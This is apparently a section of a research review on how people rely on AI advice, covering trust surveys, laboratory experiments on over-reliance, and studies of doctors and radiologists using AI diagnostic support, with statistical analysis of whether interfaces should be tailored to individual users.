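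High stated trust may also reflect confidence in institutions more than a judgement of AI output. In the researchers' model, the strongest predictor of trust combined confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI with a belief that existing laws make it safe. Its coefficient was .62, compared with −.08 for concern about AI's risks. Because all these measures came from the same questionnaire, respondents' answering habits may have inflated the .62. If people in some countries trust AI less because they have little confidence in its makers or regulators, changing how advice is displayed is unlikely to increase their trust.

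### Stated trust and checking

Many more people use AI than say they trust it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most of the time. So at least 30% of adults had used it for research without thinking they could trust it that often.

The founder of the Washington AI Network, announcing its *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), said that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. The May 2026 poll was worded differently from Quinnipiac's, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, low stated trust is poor evidence that people use AI cautiously and check what it tells them.

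Gillespie and colleagues found that 53% of employees were willing to trust AI at work. Asked how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 34% said never, 24% said rarely and 42% said sometimes or more often. The report's headline figure of 66% includes everyone who had done this, even rarely. More than half of employees said that using AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

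The researchers found that people with more AI literacy, measured mainly by self-report and training, reported both more trust in AI and more critical engagement with it. A group that reports high trust might therefore also check AI advice more often, and a company that showed that group extra warnings could be targeting the wrong people.

These answers cannot show that people relied on AI too much, because the researchers did not know whether the unchecked output was right. People may also forget how often they checked, or be reluctant to admit that they didn't. Spillner and colleagues found that stated trust is a weak guide to reliance even when researchers can observe behaviour. Some experiments find no demographic differences in reliance.

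People may also skip checking because it is difficult. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. Someone who already doubts an answer but has no easy way to check it might benefit more from a link to the source than from a warning that AI can be wrong.

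## Laboratory experiments with the general public

In surveys, younger people and frequent users report more trust in AI than older people and occasional users. Experiments can test whether the more trusting groups also follow AI advice more often, because researchers can give everyone the same cases and record each decision. So far, age, gender and personality have been weak predictors of how people use advice. People do differ, though, and those who accept many wrong recommendations early in a session tend to keep accepting them.

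### Age, gender, personality and AI literacy

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people checked comments for an imaginary social media company. An AI system had labelled 100 comments as toxic or non-toxic and highlighted the ten words that most influenced each label. Participants had 20 minutes to review as many comments as they could, and could correct the labels. Beforehand, they gave their age, gender and experience with AI, and answered ten questions about the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

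The researchers measured how actively participants engaged with the system, how much they said they trusted it, and how well they thought they understood it. They also tested actual understanding, scored out of 15. Only age and openness were clearly related to any of these outcomes. Older people and more open people understood the system less well. The model implies that a 60-year-old would score about 1.7 points lower than a 30-year-old with the same personality. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

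With eight characteristics and four outcomes, one or two of the 32 possible links would probably look significant by chance. The link between age and understanding is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001 in a model with gender and experience), but the link with openness (p = .026) could easily be a false positive.

Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be more alike than different, and they question the value of personalising explanations to such characteristics. But they did not measure reliance, so participants who trusted and understood the system equally could still have differed in how many of its wrong labels they accepted. All participants also used the same interface, so even the age difference in understanding does not show that older people need a different display, since a clearer one might help everyone.

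Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) did measure reliance in a follow-up, *Explain it Like I'm Me*. They gave 149 new participants a 44-question personality inventory and tested their AI literacy with ten multiple-choice questions instead of relying only on self-ratings. The participants then predicted whether each of eight people in 1994 American census data earned more than $50,000, first without help and again after seeing an AI prediction and a chart of the factors behind it. The AI was right in four of the eight cases.

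The researchers tested demographics, experience and personality separately in linear models, which assume that an outcome rises or falls steadily with a trait. None of these characteristics significantly predicted how often participants changed their answers or relied on the AI inappropriately. Any effect of AI literacy was harder to detect because participants had to score at least 50% on the literacy test to take part, which excluded people who know little about AI.

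Khadar and colleagues then explored models that allow curved relationships. In one, people with higher literacy scores relied inappropriately on the AI less often. The fitted relationship was a straight line, so the earlier models' inability to fit curves does not explain why they missed it. The relationship also does not appear among the significant results of a fuller model that included all the characteristics and their combinations. The finding is plausible, but it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

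### What a sample of 149 can detect

Both experiments could easily have missed weak relationships. The table gives approximate figures for a single correlation at the usual 5% significance threshold. The last column applies the earlier formula for sorting users at the median.

| True correlation between trait and reliance | Chance that 149 people reveal it | People needed for an 80% chance | Users misclassified if sorted by the trait |
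|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 23% | 783 | 47% |
| .16 | 50% | 305 | 45% |
| .23 | 81% | 147 | 43% |
| .50 | over 99% | 30 | 33% |

The correlations that a sample of 149 people tends to miss would be too weak to be of much use for tailoring. In the bank example, sorting officers by a trait improved accuracy only if the correlation was above .5, and a sample of this size would almost certainly detect a correlation that strong.

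This reasoning assumes that the experiment measures each person's reliance well. Khadar and colleagues gave each participant only eight cases. On average, participants relied on the AI inappropriately in 22% of cases, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If every participant had had the same 22% chance of doing so in each case, luck alone could have produced a standard deviation of up to 15 points. So there is no sign that participants differed in this respect, and if the experiment did not pick up any differences, no questionnaire could have predicted them.

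The results for changed answers are more informative. Participants changed 34% of their answers on average, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 17 points. The remaining variation implies lasting differences between people, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If a trait had a correlation of .5 with this lasting tendency, noise would reduce the observed correlation to about .3, which a sample of 149 would still detect about 96% of the time. So probably none of the traits predicted readiness to change answers well enough to be used to sort people by that readiness.

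Neither experiment compared two interfaces, so neither could show whether different people do best with different ones.

### Who asks for advice and who copies it

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) studied a task closer to everyday chatbot use. In the first experiment, 200 Americans, chosen to match the population by age and gender, planned a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. For each event, they could press a button to see a plan written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The researchers measured reliance as the similarity between the AI's plan and the participant's own, on a scale from 0 to 1.

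Among people who asked for advice, reliance was unrelated to gender or education, and its correlation with age was 0.00. In their survey, Gillespie and colleagues found a 13-point gap in willingness to trust AI between adults under 35 and those aged 55 and over. The two studies covered different countries and situations, but designers have no reason, based on this experiment, to expect older users to rely less on a plan they have requested.

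People who used generative AI more often relied on it more, but the correlation was .16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. In the survey, the correlation between stated trust and use was .48. Frequent users were no more likely than others to ask for advice. Even the .16 is uncertain, because Colombatto and colleagues tested many characteristics and chose their sample to give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20.

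Confidence was a much better predictor of who asked for advice. Before each event, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, while an equal increase in self-confidence divided them by about the same amount. Confidence had a much smaller effect on how closely people followed the advice once they had it, changing the similarity score by 0.02 or 0.03 per standard deviation.

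Because participants rated their confidence separately for each event, these effects partly reflect how confident people felt about a particular event. Someone who often hosts dinner parties but never camps may want help only with the camping trip. A button for requesting advice already lets people choose when to get help, without the interface having to classify them.

The similarity score does not show whether people checked the advice they copied, so the researchers secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. Participants who asked for advice supplied the missing step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who planned alone. People who ask for advice may be weaker planners, so in a second experiment with 300 people the researchers decided at random who would see it. This time they removed three steps. People who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared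 with 25% for people who did not see it.

The AI's plans were still useful. In the second experiment, people who saw them covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for those who worked alone. A designer would want to keep that benefit while helping users notice what the plans leave out. Self-confident participants included somewhat more of the steps missing from the AI's plans, but seeing the plans reduced how many people included to a similar extent at all levels of self-confidence. This result doesn't support a special warning for people who are unsure of themselves.

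### Reliance as a habit within a session

Observing each person over many decisions reveals differences in how people rely on AI that questionnaires do little to predict. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants played doctors treating sick aliens. In each puzzle, they had to work out the best medicine from an alien's symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted accepting either kind of flawed recommendation as over-reliance, a broader definition than accepting only wrong advice.

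Some participants saw the AI's recommendation immediately, others had to answer before seeing it, and a third group got a random mixture that included puzzles without AI. A small comparison group had no AI help. In one experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without countdown timers. In the other, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them.

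People differed widely in how often they accepted flawed recommendations. In the 20-minute experiment, participants who worked against the clock and saw recommendations immediately accepted 59% of the flawed ones on average. They solved a puzzle about every 41 seconds, so each would have seen roughly 12 flawed recommendations. If they had all been equally likely to accept one, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in their acceptance rates. The published figures imply about 27. Removing the variation due to chance leaves lasting differences between people with a standard deviation of about 23 points. Someone one standard deviation above the average would therefore accept about 82% of flawed recommendations, and someone one standard deviation below it about 36%.

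These differences also persisted within the session. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants at the median into over-reliers and others. In both experiments, a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second. The test results imply that about 70% of people were in the same group both times, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A small part of this consistency came from the interface, because the researchers pooled people who had seen different forms of assistance, and some forms produced more over-reliance than others throughout. With timers in the 20-minute experiment, the form of assistance accounted for only about 5% of the variation between people.

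Skill at the puzzles could explain more of this consistency. Someone who finds the rules hard to follow will be slower to notice a flawed recommendation in both halves. They might therefore consistently over-rely on AI advice in this task without having a general tendency to do so. The researchers gave everyone the same unfamiliar puzzles, which removes differences in experience but not in ability.

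A system could use someone's behaviour early in a session to decide how to help them later. It would put about 30% of people in the wrong group, judging by their behaviour in the second half. Some of these apparent errors arise because chance also affects behaviour in the second half. Allowing for this, the system would misclassify about 23% of people relative to their lasting tendency. In the bank's crossover, that would make tailoring about 0.6 percentage points more accurate than giving everyone the same interface. This is a larger gain than any of the questionnaires could achieve, but the system would need about ten minutes of observation and information on which recommendations had been flawed.

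Swaroop and colleagues explored what tailoring the interface might achieve. Among participants who received a mixture of assistance under time pressure, over-reliers got 55% of the hard puzzles right when they saw the recommendation immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. The other participants were about equally accurate either way, but faster when they saw the recommendation immediately. Making everyone answer first would therefore have produced about the same accuracy as tailoring, and the possible gain from tailoring is the time it would save the more careful users. The comparison involved only about 23 people in each group, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

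The careful users also gained more from working with the AI. They did better than both the AI alone and people without AI help, whereas over-reliers generally did not. This difference follows partly from how the groups were defined, because accepting flawed recommendations lowers accuracy. However, the pattern largely held when the researchers classified people by their behavior in the first half of the session and measured their accuracy in the second.

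Personality explained little of these large differences. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant link between over-reliance and the Big Five traits or need for cognition. They describe a few links as marginal, but their reported correlations and significance levels do not match, so the size of those links is unclear. Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found a link with need for cognition. Swaroop and colleagues measured it with only four questions, which may be too imprecise to find a modest relationship. The puzzles may also have been so absorbing that even people who do not usually enjoy thinking hard did so.

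Asking for advice is also a habit. Participants in the event-planning experiment asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked for all four events and 16 never asked. If everyone had been equally likely to ask, about 84 would have asked every time and almost everyone would have asked at least once. Khadar and colleagues found a similar division in how people described their approach. Among those who compared the AI's opinion with their own, about half said they looked at the AI's output before forming a view. The other half said they formed a view first, which amounts to self-imposed cognitive forcing.

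### How feedback changes reliance

A habit of accepting advice is less harmful if people abandon it when the advice turns out to be bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

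The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students. They learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the fifth question was one they had been unsure about, and the assistant argued for the correct answer about half the time. The third experiment assigned this feedback at random. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer on that question. Some participants in this experiment had no conversation and instead received a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer.

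The table shows the percentage of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question and form of advice | Feedback | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| Unsure, conversation | No | 90 | 89 |
| Confident and correct, conversation | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| Confident and correct, conversation | No | 38 | 48 |
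| Confident and correct, one-line hint | Yes | 25 | 6 |
| Confident and correct, one-line hint | No | 19 | 16 |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference (38% versus 48%) could be due to chance. With feedback, people relied much more on the reliable assistant, but 61% of those who were unsure of their answer still followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times in a row.

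In the third experiment, some people gave up a correct answer to follow an assistant's wrong advice. Feedback reduced the share who did this with the unreliable assistant from 48% to 21%, but raised the share who did it with the reliable one from 38% to 67%. Knowing that an assistant was usually right thus made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

This counts as over-reliance, but following the reliable assistant was a reasonable bet. After four correct answers out of four, a common rule of thumb, (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), puts the assistant's accuracy at 5/6. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were right only 55% of the time. On a two-option question, exactly one side of a disagreement must be right. If the errors of the two sides are independent, the chance that it is the assistant is

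(5/6 × 0.45) ÷ (5/6 × 0.45 + 1/6 × 0.55) = 0.80

The same calculation gives 0.14 for an assistant that had been wrong four times, so participants who received feedback were moving in a sensible direction. An experimenter who looks only at a question that a reliable assistant gets wrong will count many sensible decisions as errors.

People who received no feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, 81% of participants who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer when it was right, and 48% did when it was wrong. But doubting particular claims did not make participants sceptical of the assistant in general. In the second experiment, they rated the unreliable assistant as making more errors than the reliable one, yet followed both equally often. Students who received feedback rated the unreliable assistant's reliability at 2.5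 out of 7 on average, yet most still followed it on the last question. A trust questionnaire would have overstated how cautious these participants were.

The fourth experiment used American adults with an average age of 37 and gave all of them feedback. The advisers were either GPT-5 or other participants. On the final question, an AI that had been right all four times persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right twice persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A good record may have helped human advisers less because they often argued badly for correct answers.

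Reliance on the AI started at 83% on the first disagreement, before anyone had evidence of its accuracy. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust and lose it when they see errors. If so, people who differ in how much they rely on a system may simply have seen different numbers of its mistakes. Showing users when the system has been wrong could then help more than sorting them by personality.

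Participants may have been easier to persuade because they earned nothing extra for correct answers and because the researchers had instructed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible. The experiments also revealed the right answer seconds after the assistant gave its advice, which products rarely do. Someone who follows an AI's suggestions about a diet or a job application may wait months for a result, and may never know whether the advice caused it.

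### Comparing the person with the situation

Jones and colleagues also measured students' personal characteristics. Across the first three experiments, with 671 students, the assistant was 3.9 percentage points less likely to persuade a student for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. After a correction for testing ten traits, this result just missed the usual threshold for significance, although a related measure based on changes in confidence passed it. The assistant would be about 8 points less likely to persuade a student one standard deviation above the average than a student one standard deviation below it. By comparison, feedback alone changed the persuasiveness of the unreliable assistant by 27 points in the third experiment.

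Comparing percentage points makes the situation look somewhat more important relative to differences between people, because the researchers chose extreme conditions, and few real assistants are always right or always wrong. They also had only one decisive answer per person, which is a very noisy measure of anyone's general tendency. If people's lasting tendencies varied as much in these conversations as in the alien puzzles, where the standard deviation was 23 points, then roughly correcting for this noise gives a correlation of about −.17 between need for cognition and a person's lasting readiness to be persuaded. Sorting people by need for cognition would still misclassify about 45% of them.

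Students who rated their knowledge of a subject more highly gave more accurate initial answers, but they were no better at resisting the assistant. Their confidence in the particular answer mattered more. According to a model fitted to all four experiments, people who were right and 50% confident would give way to the assistant 82% of the time, compared with 60% for people who were right and 90% confident. Confidence made less difference to people who were wrong, who would accept the correction 83% of the time if they were 50% confident and 77% if they were 90% confident.

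An interface could use this information without knowing anything about the user's personality. It could ask how sure users are before showing advice, and encourage confident users to check before changing their answer. But almost half of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so this prompt would also slow down people who were right to change their minds.

The alien puzzles show that the person can matter as much as the situation. In the 20-minute experiment, adding timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw recommendations immediately. That 18-point increase is slightly smaller than one standard deviation of the lasting differences between people. In that task, these differences are therefore large enough to matter to a designer, but the personality questionnaires used so far do not identify which people are more prone to over-reliance.

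Tailoring can itself change how people rely on advice. Without timers, people who received recommendations for only some of the puzzles over-relied on them more than people who always received them. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, and they did not find it under time pressure. If a system withholds some advice to reduce over-reliance, the user may accept the remaining advice more readily.

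### Whether reliance carries over to other tasks and days

A person's reliance score in a single session has several components:

score = general tendency + tendency on this task + state on that day + luck

Comparing the two halves of a session separates luck from the other three components, but not those three from one another, because the task and the day are the same in both halves. Someone who over-relied throughout the alien puzzles might have a general habit of accepting AI advice, might be bad at logic puzzles or might have been tired that day.

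Designers need to know whether a person's tendency to trust AI advice is general, specific to a task, or different from day to day. If it is general, a company could measure it in one product and use the result in another. If it is specific to a task, the company would have to measure it again for every tool. If it changes from day to day, a system that relies on last week's record could give a user the wrong help.

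None of these experiments tested people again on another day or gave them a second, unrelated task with AI advice, so they do not settle the question. The event-planning experiment comes closest. In it, people were consistent in whether they asked for advice across two work events and two personal ones, but all four tasks involved writing a plan, and participants completed them in one sitting with the same AI.

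Changing conditions may weaken the pattern even within one session. In the experiment with alternating timers, over-reliance during a first shift with timers predicted over-reliance in the later shifts, but over-reliance during a first shift without timers did not. Swaroop and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people changed their behaviour after experiencing time pressure. However, the two results came from only 59 and 41 people, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Concluding that the groups differ because early over-reliance predicted later over-reliance in only one of them would be the mistake that Data Colada warns about.

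A suitable experiment would have the same people use AI advice on at least two different tasks, on at least two days, with enough wrong recommendations each time to measure over-reliance well. About 140 people returning for the second day would be enough to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of .5 between the two days from one of .3.

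## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were new to the task, so expertise could play little part in how they used AI advice. The effect of expertise is easier to test in hospitals, where a trainee and a consultant may use the same AI system to read the same scan. In some experiments, experienced doctors follow AI advice less often or lose less accuracy when it is wrong, but experience has not reliably predicted who makes better decisions with AI than without it. Many people expect a clearer difference, with trainees following wrong advice and consultants rejecting right advice, which would be a reason to give each group a different display.

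These findings are compatible, because how often people follow advice, how much wrong advice costs them and how much they benefit overall are different outcomes. The overall benefit is

net benefit = p × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and each gain or loss is a change from the person's accuracy without AI. Suppose a trainee gains 20 percentage points when the AI is right and loses 40 when it is wrong, while a consultant gains 10 and loses 10. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the trainee's net benefit is 14 points and the consultant's is 8. If it is right 70% of the time, the trainee gains only 2 points and the consultant gains 4. Wrong advice costs the trainee four times as much with either system, yet the trainee benefits more from the better one.

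### How readily professionals follow advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists, most of whom they contacted through a German professional association. The dermatologists had 0 to 50 years of experience, with an average of about 15. Each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating and could then change their own. The AI was wrong about five of the pictures, and participants knew that its overall accuracy was about 80%.

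The dermatologists rarely took the advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time (487 of 569). They missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake and gave up only 82 right answers. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, although the AI alone was right 79% of the time.

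The scoring makes participants look somewhat more stubborn than they were, because an answer counted as right only if it was clearly on the correct side of the scale. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 40 after the AI rated a malignant lesion at 80 had moved a third of the way towards the advice, but did not count as having switched. Still, participants moved only about a tenth of the way towards the advice on average.

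More experienced dermatologists trusted the system less and gave its advice less weight, but the effect was small. Küper and colleagues estimated that each year of experience reduced the weight of advice by about 0.001 through lower trust, or 0.03 over a 30-year career. Propensity to trust technology also predicted reliance, but need for cognition and interest in technology did not. Trust in the system explained about 6% of the variation in the weight of advice, a similar share to the one Spillner and colleagues found for switching in the university experiment.

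Another group of doctors followed AI advice much more often. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants classified each ear as normal, having fluid behind the eardrum, or acutely infected. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system but that one of the researchers had made up. The suggestions were wrong for three of the 21 photographs.

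| When the first answer and the AI disagreed | Dermatologists | Primary care doctors and students |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong answer although the AI was right (under-reliance) | 90% | 49% |
| Gave up a right answer because the AI was wrong (over-reliance) | 14% | 54% |

Some of the switching in the eardrum experiment was inconsistency. When the AI agreed with a right first answer, 9% of second answers were wrong, compared with 0.2% among the dermatologists, who adjusted their answer immediately. But the gap between the two experiments is far larger than the effect of experience among the dermatologists. The task, the display and the way researchers collect answers may affect reliance more than a doctor's seniority does.

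The clearest sign that novices rely more on AI comes from *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take medical images, looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of the arm and hand. They gave an answer, saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then saw its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers.

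Doctors may also fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access may have dismissed GPT-4's good suggestions or asked it poor questions. The trial did not measure which, so it does not show that they under-relied on advice they had read.

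### What wrong advice costs

The strongest evidence that experience protects doctors from wrong advice is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI system was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

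| Radiologists | Correct grades with right suggestions | Correct grades with wrong suggestions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared readings with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so it cannot show who benefited overall.

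Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. With 12 errors in 40, the table implies an overall accuracy of 61.7% for inexperienced radiologists and 71.3% for very experienced ones. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, the figures would be 76.7% and 80.5%, so the gap would shrink from 9.5 points to about 4. People might check less carefully, though, if they rarely saw a mistake.

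The results of the eardrum experiment are less simple. The next table shows all three outcomes, with over-reliance and under-reliance calculated from ratios that Hedman and colleagues report.

| Clinical experience | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without and with AI | Accuracy on all images, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 58% | 52% | 35%, 17% | 64%, 74% |
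| Up to 5 years | 55% | 50% | 40%, 24% | 61%, 73% |
| 6–10 years | 52% | 43% | 42%, 27% | 64%, 75% |
| 11 years or more | 47% | 40% | 56%, 36% | 69%, 80% |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong AI suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. They base this on the group's "automation bias" of 0.9, since they treat only values above 1 as a sign of being misled. Their published counts imply that this measure is the number of right answers people gave up divided by the number they kept, so at 0.9 the most experienced doctors gave up 47% of their right answers when the AI disagreed. Their accuracy on the images with wrong suggestions fell by 20 percentage points, more than any other group's, because they had more right answers to lose. The other groups lost 15 to 18 points, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because only three images had wrong suggestions and only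 34 doctors were in the most experienced group.

Experienced doctors were also the most willing to correct their mistakes. When the AI was right, they kept 40% of their wrong answers, compared with 52% for medical students. This lower rate of under-reliance is evidence against the idea that experts generally reject good advice.

Wrong advice lowered the student radiographers' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3. Correct advice raised accuracy by similar amounts in the two groups, 13.0 and 14.7 points respectively. This fits the idea that training mainly helps people reject bad advice. However, each participant saw only three examinations, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant.

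A much smaller study found an even larger gap. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to decide whether children's medical records justified a referral for autism. The AI highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training made the right decision in none of four cases, while those who had completed training did so in four of six. If these decisions were independent, a difference this extreme would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The wrong suggestions concerned only two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a statement in one child's record that the child had autism. Neither group did better overall with the AI than without it.

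Professionals can also make mistakes when an AI system fails to flag something. Sánchez reports a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In another experiment he describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Some of what looks like over-reliance on AI may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice.

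### Who makes better decisions with AI

A larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), tested directly whether experience predicts net benefit. It analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. They estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a rib fracture or fluid around the lungs, sometimes with the AI's estimates shown. Of the radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it. The other 33 read 60 cases both with and without AI. All 140 had training and saw examples of the AI's predictions before they started.

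Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and a reference probability, both on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, an estimate of 70 when the reference was 90 is an error of 20. The benefit of AI for each radiologist is

benefit = average error without AI − average error with AI

Across the 15 findings, the benefit of AI ranged from 1.4 points for the radiologist who improved most to −1.3 for the one who worsened most. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the benefit varied much more, from 5.6 to −8.9.

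Some of this variation is due to chance, so the researchers adjusted each radiologist's result towards the average. After this, the half of radiologists who benefited most improved by 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36. A perfect predictor of who would benefit could therefore have separated two groups whose results differed by 0.83 points.

Experience did not reliably predict which radiologists benefited more from AI. The researchers used three facts about each of 136 radiologists to predict their benefit: whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before. The group with the higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points, and the group with the lower predicted benefit by 0.09. If these two estimates are independent, their margins of error allow a true difference of up to about 0.4 points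 in the expected direction. Experience could therefore be a modest predictor, but it would not identify most of the people who benefit. None of the three characteristics predicted benefit reliably on its own, and a second measure of diagnostic accuracy gave the same result.

Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not consistently improve more with it either. The size of a radiologist's errors without AI strongly predicted their size with it, so the less accurate radiologists tended to remain less accurate than their colleagues.

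The effect of AI advice on radiologists' performance varied greatly with the AI's accuracy on each case. When its estimate was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, they did worse by 16.8 points. Errors that large were rare, with 371 compared with 176,130 estimates within 20 points. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring from these patterns how radiologists used the advice, since the reference probability and the radiologist's own estimate may also vary with the AI's error.

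### How chance creates a link between low skill and large benefit

A simple analysis of the same data would have suggested that AI helps weaker radiologists most. The reason is regression to the mean.

Suppose that a group of radiologists are all equally skilled, each with a long-run average error of 10, and that AI has no effect on any of them. On any one set of cases, by chance, half of them average an error of 12 and the other half 8. Each radiologist's luck on one set is independent of their luck on another.

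Suppose a group of radiologists are equally skilled and AI has no effect on their scores. Each scores 8 or 12 with equal probability, and lower is better. A researcher tests everyone once without AI and once with it. Of those who scored 12 without AI, half score 12 again with it and half score 8, so they average 10 and appear to have improved by 2 points. Those who scored 8 without AI also average 10 with it, so they appear to have got worse by 2 points. The researcher wrongly concludes that AI helps weak radiologists and harms strong ones.

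It is a mistake to use the same score both to judge a radiologist's skill and as the baseline for measuring improvement, because the score partly reflects luck. Split sampling avoids this by dividing the cases each radiologist read without AI into two sets. The researcher uses the first to judge skill and the second as the baseline.

| | Error of 12 on the first set | Error of 8 on the first set |
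|---|---|---|
| Average error with AI | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent benefit, starting from the first set | 12 − 10 = 2 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Average error without AI on the second set | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit, starting from the second set | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

In reality, radiologists differ in skill as well as luck. If AI helps everyone equally, and luck with and without AI is unrelated, the simple analysis still produces a false slope between error without AI and apparent benefit:

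false slope = variance due to luck ÷ (variance due to skill + variance due to luck)

The slope is 1 in the invented example, where all the variation is due to luck. Yu and colleagues ran the simple analysis on their own data to show the problem, and got a slope of 0.309. A radiologist whose error without AI was 10 points larger than another's thus appeared to benefit from AI by about 3 points more. According to the formula, luck alone could produce this slope if it accounted for 31% of the variation in error without AI. The slope was highly significant in the simple analysis (p < .001) but not statistically significant with split sampling.

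Split sampling bases each estimate of skill on fewer cases, and the added noise flattens the slope, which could hide a real relationship. The researchers corrected for this flattening. Before they adjusted for the number of tests, error without AI was significantly related to benefit for three of the 15 findings. They report that none of these relationships remained significant after the adjustment, although two of their p-values (.003 and .005) appear small enough to pass the correction they used. Skill may therefore predict benefit on some tasks, including the basic task of judging whether an X-ray is abnormal.

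### Reviews that report larger gains for novices

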